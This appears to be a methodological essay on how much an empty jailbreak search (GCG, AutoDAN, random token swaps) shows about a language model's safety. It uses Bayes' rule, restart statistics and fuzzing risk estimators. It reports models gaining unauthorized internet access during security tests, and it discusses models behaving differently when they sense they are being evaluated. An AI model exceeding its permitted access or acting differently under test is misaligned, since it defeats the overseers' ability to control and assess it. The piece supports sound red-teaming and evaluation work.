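For example, suppose a fraction 10⁻⁵⁰ of all 20-token suffixes makes a model fail. Users who typed random suffixes would practically never find one. But about 10⁴⁰ such suffixes would still exist, and GCG might reach one within its usual 256,000 evaluations because it uses the loss to guide its search.

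In principle, a subset simulation with 50 levels could estimate this share from about 45,000 samples, with a relative error of roughly 75% if the samples were independent. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show how quickly an attacker could find a working suffix, because that also depends on the barriers and basins along the search path.

Jones and colleagues point out that optimizers can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping at a local minimum. A developer worried about accidents needs to know how likely failures are under realistic use, while one worried about attackers needs to know which failures they could find by searching persistently.

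Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of the difference between estimating an output's probability and finding an input that produces it. SHA-256 is a function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. The probability that a random input produces a particular string is easy to estimate at 2⁻²⁵⁶, but finding such an input is computationally infeasible.

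## What may be concluded when a search finds nothing

When a search finds nothing, a tester should think it less likely that a failure exists. How much less likely depends on how sensitive the search is and how likely a failure seemed beforehand.

### Bayes' rule for a null result

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a failure exists, and let s be the sensitivity. The search can come back empty because it missed a real failure, which has a probability of p(1 − s), or because there was none, which has a probability of 1 − p. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a miss by the total:

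P(failure exists | none found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

Put another way, a null result multiplies the odds of a failure by 1 − s.

In the functional homotopy experiment on Llama-2, the path search by Wang and colleagues found failures for 199 of 200 requests, so failures existed for at least 199. Random swaps without the path found failures for 75, so their sensitivity on a single request is at most 75/199, or 0.38. If a tester is 90% sure that a failure exists for a request, runs the random swaps and finds nothing, the probability that one exists falls only to about 85%.

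| Search | Sensitivity | After a null, from 0.5 | From 0.9 | From 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps | at most 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| GCG | at most 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Imaginary near-perfect search | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The right starting probability that a counterexample exists depends on the claim. For a narrow claim such as "No 20-token suffix makes the model answer this request", a tester might reasonably start at 0.5. "No input makes the model do anything forbidden" covers so many inputs that even 0.99 may be too low. Starting from 0.99, a search that would find an existing counterexample 99% of the time still leaves the probability at about 0.5 when it finds nothing.

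A search that finds nothing supports a strong conclusion only if the search is very sensitive. Lowering the probability that a failure exists from 0.9 to 0.05 requires a sensitivity of 99.4%. To be 95% confident that a search is that sensitive, a tester would have to run it on about 510 independent known failures and find all of them.

The sensitivity, s, also has to account for failures the judge misses. If a search reaches one failure with a probability of 0.99 and the judge recognizes 65% of failures, s is only 0.64.

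### When the search may not work at all

A tester who is unsure of the sensitivity, s, should use its probability-weighted average. Suppose there is a 90% chance that s is 0.99 and a 10% chance that the search doesn't work on this model, so that s is 0. The average is 0.89, and a null result lowers the probability that a failure exists from 0.9 to 0.50. Without the 10% doubt, that probability would fall to 0.08.

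When a search finds nothing, it is reasonable to suspect that it missed an attack. The relaxation attack ADC found nothing on Llama-2 with a constant sparsity limit of 3, but its adaptive version succeeded on nearly every request.

Testing more requests can't establish whether a search found nothing because the model is robust or because the search is broken. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being vulnerable, the search has a 10% chance of being broken, and the search fails on all 500 requests. If the model were vulnerable and the search worked, it would almost certainly have succeeded on some of them. So either the model is robust, which had a starting probability of 0.1, or the model is vulnerable and the search is broken, which had a starting probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the model is vulnerable is therefore 0.09/0.19, or 47%. Another 500 failed attempts would leave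 it at 47%, because they are equally likely under both explanations. To tell the two apart, the tester has to run the search on requests known to break the same model.

### The rule of three

Testers often repeat a search with new random seeds. If one run has hit rate g, then n independent runs all miss with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for g gives the highest hit rate that is still plausible after n misses:

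g = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a hit, a tester can be 95% confident that the hit rate is below about 3%. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which sets the upper bound at 3 divided by the number of runs. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded.

The rule limits only how often this schedule finds a failure, so a failure may exist even if every run finds nothing. In the earlier example with two basins, the string in basin B exists, but geometric cooling ends there in fewer than one run in a hundred, so a hundred runs would miss it more than a third of the time. In the example with two dips, continuation always slides into the wide one, so its hit rate for the deep dip is zero. A million empty runs would give a correct upper limit of three in a million on that rate, even though the deep dip exists.

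The rule also requires independent runs of the same procedure. Twenty runs that all start from a row of exclamation marks put an upper bound on the hit rate for that starting point only. The 256,000 candidates in a GCG run don't count as 256,000 independent trials, because each step builds on the one before.

Even if 256,000 suffixes drawn at random all failed, that would prove little. The share of suffixes that work would probably be below one in 85,000, but with 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, about 10⁸⁵ could still work. Weighted samples from a ladder of temperatures can be used to estimate much smaller shares, but only for failure modes that the sampler enters.

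### Why restarts do not multiply

Suppose a single run finds 25% of a set of known failures. The share that ten runs would miss depends on how the hit rate varies across failures. If every failure has a hit rate of 0.25, ten runs would miss 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, on average. But one run would also find 25% on average if half the failures had a hit rate of 0.5 and the other half zero, and then ten runs would miss about 50%.

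| Runs | Missed if every hit rate is 0.25 | Missed if half are 0.5 and half are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% |
| 10 | 6% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 50% |

If failures differ in their hit rates (the chance that a single run finds them), restarts find fewer of them than the average hit rate would predict, because the first few runs find the easy failures and leave the hard ones. If the hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, R runs miss 1/(R + 1) of the failures on average. Ten runs miss about 9%, compared with 0.1% if every failure had the average hit rate of 0.5.

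The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that hit rates vary a lot between requests. If every request were equally hard, the second 500 iterations would break the same share of the remaining requests as the first 500 broke of the total. All four searches below did worse than that:

| Search | Broken after 500 | Expected after 1,000 | Broken after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps, Llama-2 | 28.0% | 48.2% | 37.5% |
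| GCG, Llama-2 | 53.5% | 78.4% | 63.5% |
| GCG, Llama-3 | 44.5% | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-3 | 17.0% | 31.1% | 19.5% |

The second 500 iterations continued the same runs, so searches that had got stuck could explain part of the shortfall. Fresh restarts would show how much of it they explain. Wang and colleagues observe that the searches without a path often solve easy requests quickly but make little progress on hard ones.

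Doubling AutoDAN's budget gained it only 2.5 points on a model where the path search broke 76.5% of the requests. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of variety in its suffixes, all of which come from one family of hand-written prompts. They conclude that assessing a model accurately requires a diverse set of attacks. A tester would probably have learned very little from more runs of AutoDAN.

A tester can measure how often repeated runs miss the same failures by running the search ten times on each known failure and recording the share found after one run, two runs and so on. If the share levels off at 50%, the sensitivity is about 50% and further restarts waste computation. Two different schedules may also miss the same failures, so the tester should count the known failures that both miss instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

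### Residual risk in fuzzing

When a fuzzer has run for a week without finding a bug, software testers have to decide what to conclude. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a solution from ecology. An ecologist who catches many insects in a rainforest will miss some rare species, but can estimate how many from the number of species caught only once. In fuzzing, an input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code corresponds to the insect's species.

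The standard tool is the Good–Turing estimator. If n inputs include f₁ paths that occurred exactly once, the probability that the next input takes a new path is about

f₁ / n

The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of paths seen exactly once by the number of inputs tried to estimate the probability that the next input will take a new path. With a million inputs and 50 such paths, the estimate is 0.005%. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimator to campaigns that have found no vulnerabilities.

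In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme define the residual risk as the probability that the next input reveals a new bug, and the discovery probability as the probability that it reveals anything new, whether a bug or an unvisited part of the code. They distinguish the two because an estimate based only on the number of bugs seen exactly once would be zero for any campaign that found no bugs. The discovery probability can't be lower than the residual risk, so a tester can stop once the estimated discovery probability falls below a chosen threshold.

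Böhme tested the approach on six security-critical programs, using 8.2 months of AFL fuzzing in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. But AFL uses earlier results to choose new inputs, while the estimators assume that every input comes from the same distribution. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that such estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk for fuzzers of this kind. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough may have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that level of risk.

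An early estimate of the risk can be too low because the probability of finding a particular bug rises during a fuzzing campaign, an effect called adaptive bias. Suppose a bug appears only when an input meets three conditions, and one random change in 10,000 meets the next condition. At the start, the chance that the next input triggers the bug is one in 10¹². Once the fuzzer has stored an input that meets one condition and starts changing that input, the chance is one in 10⁸, and after the second condition it is one in 10,000. The fuzzer needs about 30,000 inputs on average to trigger the bug, although an early estimate of the risk could be close to zero.

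Red-team optimizers have the same adaptive bias as fuzzers, by design, because a schedule is meant to change what the search does next. The rate of new findings in the hot phase of an annealing run does not predict the rate in the cold phase. Böhme and his co-authors developed two new classes of estimators to deal with adaptive bias in fuzzing.

For prompt searches, a simpler remedy is to treat each complete run as one sample, because runs with fresh seeds and starting points are independent even though the steps within them are not. Suppose 200 runs end in 12 distinct kinds of answer, none forbidden, and six of those kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then 6/200, so the next run has about a 3% chance of ending in a new kind of answer, which is a reason to keep going. If every kind had appeared many times, more runs of the same schedule would probably add nothing, and the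 tester should switch to another schedule.

Some stopping rules end a search when its progress slows. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the example of ending a fuzzing campaign when it finds fewer than ten new code branches in 15 minutes. Such a rule saves computation, but a fuzzer's progress can stall while bugs remain.

### Can a search show that failures are absent?

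Researchers disagree about how much a null result can prove. On one view, the stronger the search, the stronger the evidence a null result provides. *Claudini* argues that a defence should at minimum face attack algorithms that AI agents have developed and tuned automatically. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, the best existing method succeeded in 82% of tests after automatic tuning, while the agents' best method succeeded in all of them. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the corresponding rates were 47.5% and 80%, so the existing method's sensitivity, the share of breakable cases it broke, was at most 0.59.

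But an automated search can be weaker than its description suggests. In the task with random target strings, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with a library of 33 earlier attacks and their results, but 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it. A reader who knows only that an AI agent spent weeks attacking a model can't tell which of these searches the agent's search resembled. Nobody can measure how many failures a method that doesn't exist yet would find.

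These are good reasons to use a low value of s, but a null result still lowers the probability of a failure at least slightly if the search's sensitivity is above zero.

A stricter view holds that attacks can only refute a claim of safety. Böhme cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that, however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, the tester can't report with any confidence that none exists. By contrast, a formal verifier that finishes without finding a counterexample guarantees that no input breaks the rule it checked.

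Hamlet and Taylor are right that repeated misses can't exclude a failure the search has no chance of finding. Bayes' rule can support a stronger conclusion, but it requires a starting probability and a measured sensitivity, and a tester can be wrong about both. Proofs are also limited, because they cover only what someone has formally specified. In July 2017, a hacker stole $31 million from Ethereum users through the software implementation of a protocol that had passed formal verification.

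Language models add a further difficulty because nobody can define a harmful answer exactly. A tester can easily prove that an output filter never lets a certain code word through, but the model might still spell the word backwards. Proofs are therefore most useful where the forbidden behaviour has an exact definition. Where a human or a judge model has to recognize the behaviour, testers still have to rely on searches.

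Others would base the case for safety on limits to what the model can do or reach. If a model lacks the skill to carry out an attack, a jailbreak can't supply it, and a model without network access can't break into other systems. The developer then doesn't need to find every failure, but someone has to establish the limits, and tests of limits can miss things too.

The limits can also become outdated. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of how far its models could automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

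Limits on access can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

The search for these cases also shows how a null result can change when more transcripts are searched. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, so repeating it on the original transcripts could not have revealed that incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found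 the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four known cases is only a small test of sensitivity. The cases were not independent, because all four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. Even if they had been independent, the result would support 95% confidence only that the sensitivity is above 47%. The wider scan is much better evidence than the first, mainly because it covered far more places where an incident could be.

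### METR's review of a claim of low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues goals its developers did not intend. One supporting claim rests on the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for unwanted behaviour. To the extent that the assessment found no such misalignment, this is an argument from a null result, so its strength depends on whether the tests would have found misalignment if it existed. A reviewer can doubt that they would have and still agree with the report's conclusion.

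Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

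Bayes' rule shows why these judgements are consistent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 5% probability that a model is both misaligned and capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A null result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.5 lowers this to 2.6%, and a worthless test leaves it at 5%. The risk is low either way, so the conclusion hardly depends on the test. Now suppose a more capable model raises the starting probability to 50%. The same two tests leave 33% and 50%, so a claim of low risk would need a much more sensitive test. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assessment that relies on a model's limited capability can't simply carry over to a more capable one.

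METR (2026) had raised the same issue in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which may be lower if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. A failure that occurs only outside tests has a hit rate of zero in them, so restarts would never reveal it. Anthropic's August report lists evaluation awareness among its limitations.

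METR judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low, but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. Public use is also a search, with a huge number of inputs and no optimizer. It tends to reveal failures that are common in ordinary requests, but often misses those that need a rare trigger or a determined attacker.

The terms of a review also affect what readers can conclude from it. The October review, which METR describes as relatively lightweight, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Otherwise, readers would have to wonder whether a worse result would have been published.

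*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without solving the problem. In this report's terms, nobody knows s for such tests. Testers who search for prompts, however, can estimate s by planting failures or collecting old ones and counting how many the search finds.

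### What to report

A null result is useful to others only if they can estimate how sensitive the search was. To do that, they need to know the five choices that define any search, the tests of the search itself, and the rule for ending it. The tuning effort also belongs in the report, because the same algorithm with the same settings can work well on one model and fail on another.

Testers often leave the stopping rule out of their reports, although it can change the meaning of the result. Suppose a developer patches a model and searches it again until the result is clean. If the sensitivity is 0.38, the rounds are independent and the patches fix nothing, there is about a 95% chance of at least one clean result in three rounds. A reader who sees only the clean round would credit the patches. The report should include every round, with its date and the changes made between rounds.

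A complete report could look like this invented example, in which a model has instructions never to reveal a code word:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Raise the probability that the model outputs the code word; an exact string match decides success |
| Allowed moves | Single-token swaps in a 20-token suffix |
| Schedule | Zero temperature, with reheating after 50 steps without improvement |
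| Tuning effort | 100 trials on two other models, and the same number for the second schedule |
| Budget | 500 steps of 512 candidates per run |
| Seeds | 20 runs from different random suffixes, with final losses between 0.9 and 2.3 |
| Sensitivity on known failures | 28 of 40 found, with 20 runs per case |
| Second schedule of a different kind | A path through weakened models, which found 24 of the same 40; the two schedules together found 32 |
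| Stopping rule | 20 runs per schedule, fixed in advance; no earlier rounds |

Together, the two schedules found 32 of the 40 known failures, a sensitivity of 80%. Multiplying their miss rates (0.3 × 0.4 = 12%) would give a sensitivity of 88%, but the schedules tend to miss the same failures. If a failure was thought 90% likely before the searches, its probability falls to 64% when both find nothing. With only 40 known cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 64% and 91%, which puts the probability of a failure between 45% and 76%. If natural failures are harder to find than the known ones, the probability is higher.
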